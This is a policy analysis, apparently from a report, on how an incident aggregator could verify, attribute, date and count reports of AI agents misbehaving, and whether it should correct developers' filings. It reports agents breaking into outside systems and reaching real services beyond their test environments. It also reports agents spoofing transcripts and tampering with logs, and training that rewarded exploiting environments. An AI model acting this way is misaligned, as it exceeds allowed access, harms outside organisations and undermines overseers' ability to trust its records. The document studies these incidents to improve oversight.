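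Some disagreements come from overlapping categories. For example, getting a chatbot to help with a harmful request is misuse. In slides for the NIST workshop, Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued that it is also a security incident if the provider had set the model up to refuse. An aggregator that allows only one label will lose information, so it should allow both.

### Comparing the accounts

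Hugging Face's first statement is valuable because the company wrote it before it knew who was responsible, so it could not have adjusted its account to match OpenAI's. The later accounts are less independent. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate what its models had done in both companies' networks. This probably made OpenAI's report more accurate, but agreement between the two companies in August is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in July. The aggregator should note when each party wrote its account and what it had already seen.

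The accounts also differ in how much damage they describe. In July Hugging Face mentioned some datasets and several credentials, while OpenAI's August report listed 41machines and four code repositories. This difference doesn't suggest dishonesty, because Hugging Face had said it was still investigating. A later account that left out harm described in the earlier one, without explanation, would have been more worrying.

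An aggregator should also consider whether a statement benefits the developer making it. OpenAI had little to gain from saying that its own models broke into another company, so that admission is fairly credible without further evidence. Its statement that no customer data was affected may well be true, but it suits the company, so an aggregator should ask for the evidence behind it.

The aggregator should ask about even small differences between accounts of an incident. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the scope of the outside investigation as 7 to 13 July. The version on Redwood Research's website, by Wijk and colleagues, lists 26 June to 13 July. There may be a simple explanation, but the aggregator needs to know which weeks someone outside OpenAI has examined.

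### What evidence can settle

The federal guidance that NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026 consists of ten voluntary practices, several of which concern evidence. According to National Law Review's summary, developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. The agents should have no access to the logs or to the monitors that produce them. Developers should also preserve any model weights, intermediate versions, test environments, network logs and rejected actions that are needed for an investigation.

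Blocked actions are easy to overlook. If a developer's controls stop an agent from reaching another company, that company will have no record of the attempt. The attempt may be the only evidence of a near miss, or of what the agent tried before it found something that worked.

The rule about keeping logs out of reach would have mattered in July, because the agents tried to tamper with the logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A transcript records what an agent wrote, which may be false. In TechRadar, the co-founder of a security firm recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and relying on the logs of the system it acted on.

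That is good advice, but the affected party's logs also have limits. An intruder with full control of a machine may be able to alter the logs stored there, so copies sent elsewhere as events happen are safer. Hugging Face could see only what happened in its own systems, not in the other accounts the agents entered. Logs may also be deleted before anyone discovers an incident. The same TechRadar article mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. If the recipient had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have had nothing to compare with Anthropic's account.

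### Which agent did it?

Attribution means connecting an action to whoever or whatever carried it out. For AI agents, the aggregator may need to identify the developer, the model and the particular agent (one running copy of the model with its own task), and identifying each requires different records.

In an invented example, the affected company's log shows a download at 14:03:22 from a certain network address. The developer's network log shows that a request left one of its test environments through that address a second earlier. The log of that environment shows that agent 417 was running there on an unreleased model. From these three records, the aggregator can identify the developer, the agent and the model. If forty test environments share the same outgoing address and the developer keeps no record of which one sent each request, the aggregator can identify the developer but not the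 agent.

Giving every agent its own short-lived credential, as the TechRadar article recommends, makes this easier. It doesn't help when an agent uses a stolen credential, because the affected company's log then shows only whose credential was used. The agents in July used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed in public, which may help explain why the company could describe the intruder's actions in detail without knowing whose agent it was.

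Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents work in teams. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents delegated work to each other, so the agent that downloaded a file may have been acting on another agent's discovery. The developer and the model version are probably enough for a public record. Explaining the incident also requires knowing who instructed whom, and only the developer is likely to have the messages that show this.

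GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable attribution and specify what data developers must preserve. Specifying the data seems more urgent, because an aggregator can analyse a preserved log months later but cannot recover one that the developer has deleted, whatever its legal powers. However, prompts, outputs and records of tool use may contain private information, and MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a tension between keeping such records and protecting that information. An aggregator can limit the problem by leaving the full logs with the developer, taking a fingerprint of them on the first day, and asking only for the parts it needs.

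### Why running it again may not help

An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the same input, but AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which the NIST workshop identified as an obstacle to forensic work. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take different actions. Websites also change, and companies fix the weaknesses that the agent exploited.

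If a model escapes its test environment in 2% of runs, an investigator who repeats the test 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing an escape, and needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Doing 150 runs is feasible for one agent and a short task. In July, though, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over several days, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze. Each repetition would be a large experiment and would need very secure isolation to avoid causing a second breach.

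A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it never happened. A successful attempt proves only that the model can behave this way, so the aggregator still has to check the logs to see whether it did so on the day in question. Reproduction is more useful for finding the cause. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They could also remove some of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

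None of this is possible if the developer has discarded the model. OpenAI disabled the unreleased model and shut down the test environment, which was sensible for safety. A developer can take these steps and still keep a sealed copy. The October practices cover both shutdown and preservation.

### Using AI to read the evidence

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their board, according to noze. At one message a minute, three people working full time would need nearly ten weeks to read them. The outside researchers had six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the breach.

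This only partly worked. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. According to Mother Jones, the investigators noticed no specific cases of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected it.

Leading commercial models refused some of Hugging Face's requests because the attack log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face analysed the log with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. GLM 5.2 and the intruder came from different developers, although Hugging Face didn't yet know this. The October practices recommend this kind of cross-check, by models outside the family involved in the incident, and recommend that humans verify the key facts.

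An aggregator could also have a person check a random sample of the AI's summaries, but a sample can easily miss a handful of false ones, as it can with training segments. A person needs to read the passages used to establish who did what, even if they aren't in the sample.

### Deciding what the entry should say

Judging by the published accounts, some statements in the Hugging Face report have far better support than others. The aggregator could therefore give each important statement its own status, rather than marking the whole report "verified" or "unverified".

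| Statement | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July | Both companies, from their own records | Corroborated |
| The agents ran on OpenAI's models | OpenAI's admission, and outside researchers who examined the agents' records | Corroborated |
| About 1,200 agents coordinated with each other | Outside researchers, using OpenAI's records | Supported, but all the records come from one party |
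| The agents entered four accounts on other services | OpenAI | Reported by the developer only |
| Hugging Face credentials that agents found around late May had no connection with the July breach | OpenAI, which says only that this appears to be so | Unresolved |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which may have contributed | OpenAI's own finding | Cause unresolved |

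The limits on the outside investigation explain much of the lower half. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of a single week, although the events in OpenAI's own account began in May. OpenAI also controlled what the researchers could publish, though Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. An aggregator with legal powers could ask for the May and June logs and the names of the four services, then contact those services directly. If OpenAI refused or the answers conflicted, a separate body would need to decide the dispute.

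### How existing aggregators check

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and published material, such as news articles, legal allegations and company disclosures. When Paeth and colleagues described it, the database linked more than 3,000 reports to about 750 incidents, roughly four for each. Editors can compare these reports, but often lack basic technical facts and can't compel a developer to supply them. McGregor (2026) acknowledges in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years the database is still refining its criteria for what to include.

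One of its classification schemes handles uncertainty well. Annotators record whether each fact about the cause is known or only potential, quote the text they relied on and explain their reasoning. A later editor can then upgrade or downgrade a single fact without starting again. But the scheme takes a lot of work, and annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents, a quarter of the total. Paeth and colleagues also warn that mandatory reporting won't supply every missing fact, since developers' logs may be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed.

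The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers far more events by using AI to find, summarise and label news stories. By mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. Each entry includes an AI-written reason for its label, which makes mistakes easier to spot. For example, researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in voting equipment in the US state of Georgia to match voters to their ballots. The monitor labelled this an incident because the researchers had demonstrated the flaw, but many people would call it a hazard, since the entry doesn't mention anyone actually exposing a voter's ballot.

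The monitor also lets duplicates through. Two entries dated 12 September describe what looks like the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, and the monitor counts both as hazards. As the OECD says, the monitor tracks media discourse. It is useful for finding events to look into, but it sorts journalists' reports without testing whether they are true.

California's Office of Emergency Services is in a better position than either, because developers have to report to it directly. It must review their reports, and the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, lets it pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must publish anonymised yearly totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed. It doesn't have to review reports from the public, however. A company like Hugging Face, reporting an attack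 by another firm's model, would presumably count as a member of the public, so the office could leave its report unread even though it came from the party with the best independent records.

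## Finding incidents that were reported late or not at all

An aggregator can check only the reports it receives, and in 2026 the public learned about misbehaving AI agents from other sources. The sources GovAI lists are independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and announcements by the developers. On 4 August, for example, the UK AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. One had reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) in the US Congress. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that researchers at the lab Transluce detected a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website, apparently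 by agents linked to OpenAI.

An incident can be missing from an official record because the law did not cover it, the developer did not notice it, or the developer noticed it and did not report it. Only the last is concealment, but the aggregator cannot tell from the record alone which of the three happened.

### Incidents outside the law

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A filter marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator saw it. On a plain reading, no state law would require Anthropic to report this, because nobody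 was hurt. The model may also fall below the states' compute threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line.

The EU's incident reporting rules have different gaps. Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving AI in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-linked group split the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude, so no single event would clearly have been reportable. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices without explicitly coordinating, so it is hard to say which firm should have reported the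 incident. The draft also gave users, researchers and campaign groups no structured way to report incidents themselves.

An aggregator can't close these gaps by investigating developers, but it could keep a list of events it hears about that no rule covers and send the list to legislators each year.

### Incidents that the developer did not notice

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other developers searched their old records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations (Fortune, 2026). The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had known about any of them, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside company, which had set up test environments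 that were supposed to be closed but could reach the internet.

That review covered only hacking tests. Anthropic then extended it to many other runs in which Claude could have gone online, looking first for severe cases and later for milder ones. It found most of the cases in its October report this way, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). That month Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip, and the State Department said that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 applications for US visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found and submitted the real one. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none.

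OpenAI's own search of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" found a June break-in at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved some files that were not public. The Australian government hadn't noticed the break-in either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

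The state laws handle this situation badly. Their reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, so a developer that never searches its records will rarely miss a deadline.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a hacking exercise run by the testing firm Irregular. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

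Google believed it did not have to disclose the incidents publicly. According to RTVI's *Нейросеть от Google случайно взломала три реальные компании во время теста* (2026), which summarises the Journal's reporting, Google argued that the companies had suffered no harm and that Gemini had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Google compared the case to bug bounties, in which companies pay researchers who find security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, replied that Google was hiding behind customs developed for a different problem. He thinks the public has a right to know when models hack real systems.

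But Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, so "concealment" seems too strong a word. Still, a public database compiled in August would have had no entry for Gemini.

It is harder to tell whether a developer noticed something and did nothing about it. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed anomalous activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outgoing network traffic. The office also asked whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had not addressed the first question in its reply to an earlier letter. If someone did see odd traffic, only internal messages, logs and interviews could show whether that person misread it or hid it.

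### Five dates for each incident

A "delay" in reporting can mean different intervals, so an aggregator should record when an incident happened, when the developer detected it, and when the victim, the government and the public each heard about it. The table gives these dates for the four cases, using local time for the Medicare breach.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal | Gemini break-ins | Visa forms |
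|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June | May | May and August, year disputed |
| Detection by developer | 28 September | By 12 August | Late July, from Irregular | Late September |
| Notice to victim | 7 October | 10 September | Date not public | 8 October |
| Notice to national authorities | 9 October | 15 September, from the victim | Date not public | By 9 October |
| Publication | 9 October | 24 September | 18 September | 9 October |

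Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, and Philadelphia police received notice of it 9 days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. OpenAI took 54 days to detect the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

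Better monitoring would have helped most in Philadelphia, while a legal deadline would have helped more in Australia. If California's deadline of 15 days from discovery had applied, Anthropic would have met it, having taken nine days, but OpenAI, which took 29, would have missed it. Both would probably have missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

The Medicare notice was also delayed after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tip-offs, and staff first saw the message nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. An aggregator that recorded only "victim notified: 10 September" would miss these delays, so it should also ask when a person on the receiving end acknowledged the notice.

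Even simple dates need checking. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the widely quoted figure of 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's emailed notice. That figure combines the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the notice. The gap was 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country.

The visa forms pose a bigger problem. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2026. Depending on which date is right, Anthropic took either about 13 months or less than two to notice those 19 forms. The State Department should be able to settle the date from its server records.

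Long delays also cause evidence to be lost. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. On that schedule, Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save their logs, and Services Australia would have had seven. Logs of the Gemini break-ins would have been gone by the end of August, about three weeks before Google publicly confirmed the break-ins.

### Were there 30 incidents or more than 80?

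The same TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the number of incidents is "most likely over 80", based on a personal tally of developers' reports and "documented instances". The article provides no list, no definition of an incident and no rule for separating one incident from another. A security vendor also benefits when threats look large, which is a reason to ask for the list but not to assume the number is wrong.

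The counting rule alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose the 30 accounts treat the visa applications as one incident. Counting each application separately adds 19. The article also mentions a malicious software package that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed, and counting each installation separately adds another 14. The total is then 63, without any new events being discovered. Irregular instead treated the break-ins at four developers as one issue.

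A total of more than 30 incidents is plausible, since developers were still finding old cases in October and what their reviews found depended on what they searched for. But nobody can check the figure of 80, so an aggregator should not publish it as an estimate of how many incidents developers failed to report.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If half the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

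An aggregator could use developers' filings as one list and victims' reports as the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first contains 30 incidents and the second 40, and that 15 appear on both:

estimated total = (30 × 40) / 15 = 80

The victims' list includes half of the incidents that developers filed (15 of 30). If it includes half of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of about 80. The two lists together contain 30 + 40 − 15 = 55 different incidents, so about 25 are on neither. (The match with the Mitiga tally is a coincidence.) With lists this short, chance alone gives the estimated total a range of about 60 to 100.

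The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is often false for AI incidents. If there were 120 incidents, independent lists of 30 and 40 would share about 10. If victims learned of another five only because developers told them, the overlap would rise to 15 and the estimate would fall to 80, which is 40 too low. News coverage has the same problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its news-based monitor, describes the three incidents from Anthropic's first review. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had known about them, so the news almost certainly began with Anthropic's own announcement. Comparing such entries with Anthropic's filings would make the record look nearly complete.

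Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This can happen when victims don't bother to report an incident that the developer has already filed. Failing to match reports of the same event also raises the estimate. In the example, missing three of the 15 matches raises it from 80 to 100.

Differences in visibility can make the estimate too low even when the people compiling the lists don't copy from each other. If there are 20 conspicuous incidents and 80 quiet ones, and two lists each catch 90% of the conspicuous and 10% of the quiet, each list will have about 26 entries and they will share about 17. The estimate is then 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, when the true total is 100. Estimating the two groups separately corrects this in theory, but the lists would share only about one quiet incident, which is far too few to rely on.

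An aggregator should therefore usually treat the result as a rough minimum, unless it has reason to think the overlap is too small. A third list, such as one from testing companies, would help show which lists depend on each other. But adding more lists can't reveal incidents that nobody could have detected.

### Other signs that a report is missing

Testing companies may be the most useful source that aggregators neglect. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about the breaches in late July, but the four disclosed them separately, with Google last. If Irregular had also been required to notify an aggregator, it would have known in July which four developers should file reports.

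Even without such a notice, Google's silence was some evidence of an unreported incident. By late August the other three had disclosed break-ins during tests, and Google was of similar size and did similar work. A letter asking whether it had used the same testing company, and what it had found, would have taken almost no effort. Silence from a small developer that runs few agents is weaker evidence, because the developer may simply have had no incidents.

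The aggregator can quantify this comparison with reporting rates. Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in about 141,000 runs, or roughly 21 per million. A developer that reported none in a million similar runs would be far below that rate. It might still be honest, because Anthropic's three incidents all arose from test environments with unintended internet access, and a developer whose environments were properly closed could have had no incidents. The aggregator would also need to know the number of runs and the kind of work the agents did, which California's incident form doesn't collect.

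Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe how US health agencies collect reports of problems after vaccination and compare their frequency with an expected baseline. This comparison showed that reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccines were unusually frequent. Dai and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which people affected by an AI system could report their experiences and an administrator would combine the reports over time. An aggregator could look for unusually low reporting rates as well as high ones.

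Reports from the public can reveal faults that the developer missed. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that an update had made it validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But as Dai and colleagues point out, social media tends to reveal only the kinds of problem that spread well there. Victims, too, can report only the problems they know about, so Philadelphia police could not complain about a tip that was sitting in a spam filter.

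### Why a high count may be good news

Anthropic's incident count rose in October partly because the company searched more runs and included milder cases. An aggregator that ranked developers by number of incidents would have penalised Anthropic for searching more thoroughly.

Suppose developer A has 50 incidents and detects 60% of them, while developer B has 100 and detects 10%. A files 30 reports and B files 10, so B looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. Likewise, a rise in California's yearly totals could be due to more dangerous agents or to better monitoring by developers.

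To tell these apart, the aggregator needs to know how hard each developer looked. It could ask how many runs the developer scanned, over what period, and for what kinds of behaviour. It could also have someone plant artificial incidents in the transcripts before a review. If the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted cases, their detection rate is 75%, so finding 30 real incidents would suggest a true total of about 40. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true total could be higher. No current law requires such a test.

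### Near misses and internal use

All four cases in the table happened while developers were testing or training their models. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and to near misses. Hoefer argues that collecting many near-miss reports could show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. TechRadar's contributor wants companies that use AI agents to publish their own near misses too, because a developer can see what its agent attempted but often can't see how the attempt affected the customer's systems.

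In August, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change that would extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would probably have covered the Medicare and Gemini break-ins, but it would not have covered the false police tip or the visa applications, which were submitted through forms open to anyone.

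The main objection to a broader reporting duty is that it would overload the aggregator. If a developer makes two billion agent runs and one in a million contains a near miss, it will file 2,000 reports. Reading them at two hours each would keep two officials busy for a year. If the rate is one in 100,000, the aggregator needs about twenty officials for that developer alone. Important warnings can be delayed even at much lower volumes, as when the Medicare email waited a day and a half in a mailbox meant for such warnings.

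This is a good argument against requiring a full report of every near miss, but not against collecting them. Developers could promptly file an individual report whenever an agent reached a system outside the company or only luck prevented harm. They could report the rest as quarterly counts by type, with the number of runs searched, and keep the records so that the aggregator can inspect a random sample. The false tip and the visa forms would then have required individual reports, while an attempt blocked by the developer's controls would usually be included in the quarterly counts.

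The US government still has to decide such details. Its Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how developers report incidents to federal officials. Hoefer warns that candid reports could also help plaintiffs and prosecutors, which gives developers a reason to write as little as the form allows.

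## Whether the aggregator should only collect or also correct

When an aggregator finds a discrepancy, it has to decide what to do with the entry. Suppose developer A declares 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a model, but its chip-hours and energy use both point to about 3 × 10^26. The aggregator has five options, each a stronger intervention than the one before. It can:

1. store the filing as it is, so that the record shows only 1.5 × 10^26;
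2. return it for amendment, telling A what looks wrong and leaving A to change the figure;
3. attach a warning that other evidence conflicts with the figure;
4. publish its own estimate of 3 × 10^26 beside A's figure;
5. replace A's figure with 3 × 10^26, in the record and in every total.

The aggregator has the same choices with incident reports. If a developer reports that its agent never left the test environment, but another company's logs show the agent downloading files, the aggregator can ask the developer for an amended report, publish the other company's account beside the original, or rewrite the entry.

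The aggregator needs only good reason to think a filing is wrong before it sends a question or attaches a warning. Publishing an estimate or replacing a figure also requires knowing roughly what the right answer is, which is much harder.

### The case for only collecting

A developer is responsible for the figure it files. If the aggregator replaces that figure, the developer can later say the number in the record isn't its own. And if the error turns out to be fraud, the aggregator will have destroyed its best evidence by overwriting the filing.

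Correcting some filings and not others also makes comparisons between developers unfair. An aggregator might have energy data for developer A but not for its main competitor, B. If both declared half their true compute and the aggregator corrected only A's figure, the ratio of A's compute to B's would appear to be twice its true value. Leaving both figures uncorrected would at least keep the ratio right.

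Correcting reports could also make developers less candid, because a developer that expects officials to rewrite its account has a reason to disclose as little as it legally can. This matters more for incident reports than for compute declarations, because much of an incident report's value comes from details that the form doesn't require.

The aggregator may also know less than the developer. Outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's recent models, so an aggregator that replaced an honest declaration with an outside estimate would probably have made its record less accurate.

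Some incidents have no correct value to enter. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use or when the harm ended. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. An official who changed that count would be applying a different counting rule rather than fixing an error.

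Finally, a wrong correction is the aggregator's own mistake. Raising a figure from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 would make it look as if a developer had failed to notify the European Commission, and customers or investors might act on that impression. The developer would have good reason to blame the aggregator and perhaps to sue it.

### The case for correcting

The aggregator also publishes totals across developers, which weakens its claim to neutrality. If it believes that developer A used 3 × 10^26 FLOP but adds A's declared 1.5 × 10^26 to the total, it is publishing a number it thinks is wrong. Legislators who use the total to set a compute threshold will not see A's filing or the evidence against it.

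Storing every filing uncorrected also rewards carelessness. A developer that checks its logs thoroughly has to pay for the work and may find extra compute to declare, while one that guesses low saves the money and appears to use less compute than it does. If the aggregator treats both filings alike, staff who want to check the logs properly will find it harder to get the time.

Some errors are obvious without technical expertise, which weakens the argument about expertise. Suppose a declaration lists 300 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens and a total of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter-based formula gives 2.7 × 10^25, so someone has probably typed the wrong exponent. An official can find this discrepancy with a calculator and ask the developer about it.

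On the other hand, correction could make filers more careless, because a developer that knows officials will fix its mistakes has less reason to look for them. Returning the filing avoids this problem because the developer has to make the corrections itself. The objections to correction are strongest when the aggregator replaces figures. Most of them don't apply to returning the filing, which leaves the developer responsible for the figure and exposes the aggregator to little risk.

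Returning a filing for correction doesn't work if the developer doesn't answer, has gone out of business or insists that the filing was right. The aggregator should then at least attach a warning to the filing. It should also add its own estimate if the evidence is good and the error would noticeably change something it publishes. Replacing the developer's figure seems justified only in calculations that can't use two values, and even then the original should stay in the record.

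### Five developers and three statistics

An error noticeably changes some published statistics but not others. Suppose developers A, B, C, D and E have each trained one model, and their true compute is 30, 10, 5, 2 and 1, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The total is 48 and the median is 5. Only A is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since B is exactly at it. The table shows how a single error affects these statistics.

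| Error | Total | Median | Developers above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| A declares 15, half the true figure | 33 (down 31%) | 5 | 1 |
| B declares 11 | 49 (up 2%) | 5 | 2 |
| C declares 2.5, half the true figure | 45.5 (down 5%) | 2.5 (down 50%) | 1 |
| E files nothing | 47 (down 2%) | 7.5 (up 50%) | 1 |
| The aggregator wrongly changes C's figure to 20 | 63 (up 31%) | 10 (up 100%) | 2 |

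If the aggregator publishes only the total, it should spend most of its effort checking A, because a proportionally equal error by E would change the total by only 1%. If it publishes the median, A's error doesn't change the result, but C's error halves it. If it publishes the number of developers above a threshold, it should most carefully check those close to the threshold, such as B, where a 10% error doubles the count.

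The last row of the table shows the risk of correcting figures. Overestimating C's compute fourfold shifts the total as far as A's false declaration does, but in the opposite direction, and also doubles the median and the number above the threshold. An aggregator that can't estimate compute with less than a fourfold error should not change C's figure.

Some large errors by A would change the median too. If A declared 4, the median would fall from 5 to 4. A would also look like a medium-sized developer, so an aggregator that checked only the largest filings would miss it. The aggregator therefore has to use outside evidence, such as who owns the biggest clusters, as well as the filings to decide whom to check.

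### Greenhouse gas reports in the United States: return and resubmit

Large American emitters of greenhouse gases report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Like AI developers, they calculate their own figures from records that the recipient doesn't normally see. According to eCFR's *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*, which reproduces the rule as it stood in July 2026, the EPA can check a report against any credible evidence and audit selected facilities.

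If the EPA finds a "substantive error", it can write to the company to identify the error. The company then has 45 days either to resubmit a corrected report or to show that the error doesn't exist or isn't substantive. A company that emails a request before the deadline automatically gets another 30 days. If it shows that it needs more time, the deadline can be extended further, up to 180 days after the first notice. A company that discovers a substantive error itself must also send a corrected report within 45 days.

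The definition of a substantive error, which is useful for compute, covers any error that affects the quantity reported and anything else that prevents the agency from validating or verifying the data. Under this definition, the aggregator would have to return a compute declaration that gave a plausible total but left out the chip-hours and token counts, even if the total later proved right. An AI aggregator would have to adapt the first part of the definition, since a small revision within the permitted margin of error hardly justifies a new filing unless it takes the model across a threshold.

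Companies must also list each input for which they filled in missing data, and for how many hours of the year they did so. A compute declaration could do the same, for example by stating that utilisation was measured for 60 days and assumed for the other 19. The aggregator would then know which part of the calculation to question.

The company makes the correction at every stage of this procedure. EPA's *What do I do if I see an error in the data* says the agency updates its published data as resubmissions arrive, and invites the public to report mistakes, such as a facility in the wrong place on the map. Outsiders can spot such mistakes because they can see entries for individual facilities.

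### The CVE list: a disputed mark

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international list of security flaws in software and hardware. Several hundred organisations, many of which make the affected products, write and own the records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise owners to correct materially wrong information, but allow them to weigh the effort of an update against its value and the record's age.

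Anyone may dispute a record. If the disagreement lasts, the record can carry a "disputed" tag, which must come with an explanation. Members of the programme that display the record elsewhere must show both. This is a sensible rule for AI aggregators to copy, because other databases and news reports will reuse their figures and could otherwise lose the warning.

In ordinary cases, the tag lets the programme warn readers without deciding who is right. But if an owner fails to make a critical correction in an emergency, one of the programme's top-level supervisors may ask its secretariat to change the record.

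An older version of the CVE Program's dispute procedure (2022) also used the "disputed" tag when a dispute was valid but the owner refused to change the record. Another organisation added the tag and the reasons after the parties had exhausted their appeals. The programme replaced this version in July 2025. CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledges that many people often felt the process was a "black box".

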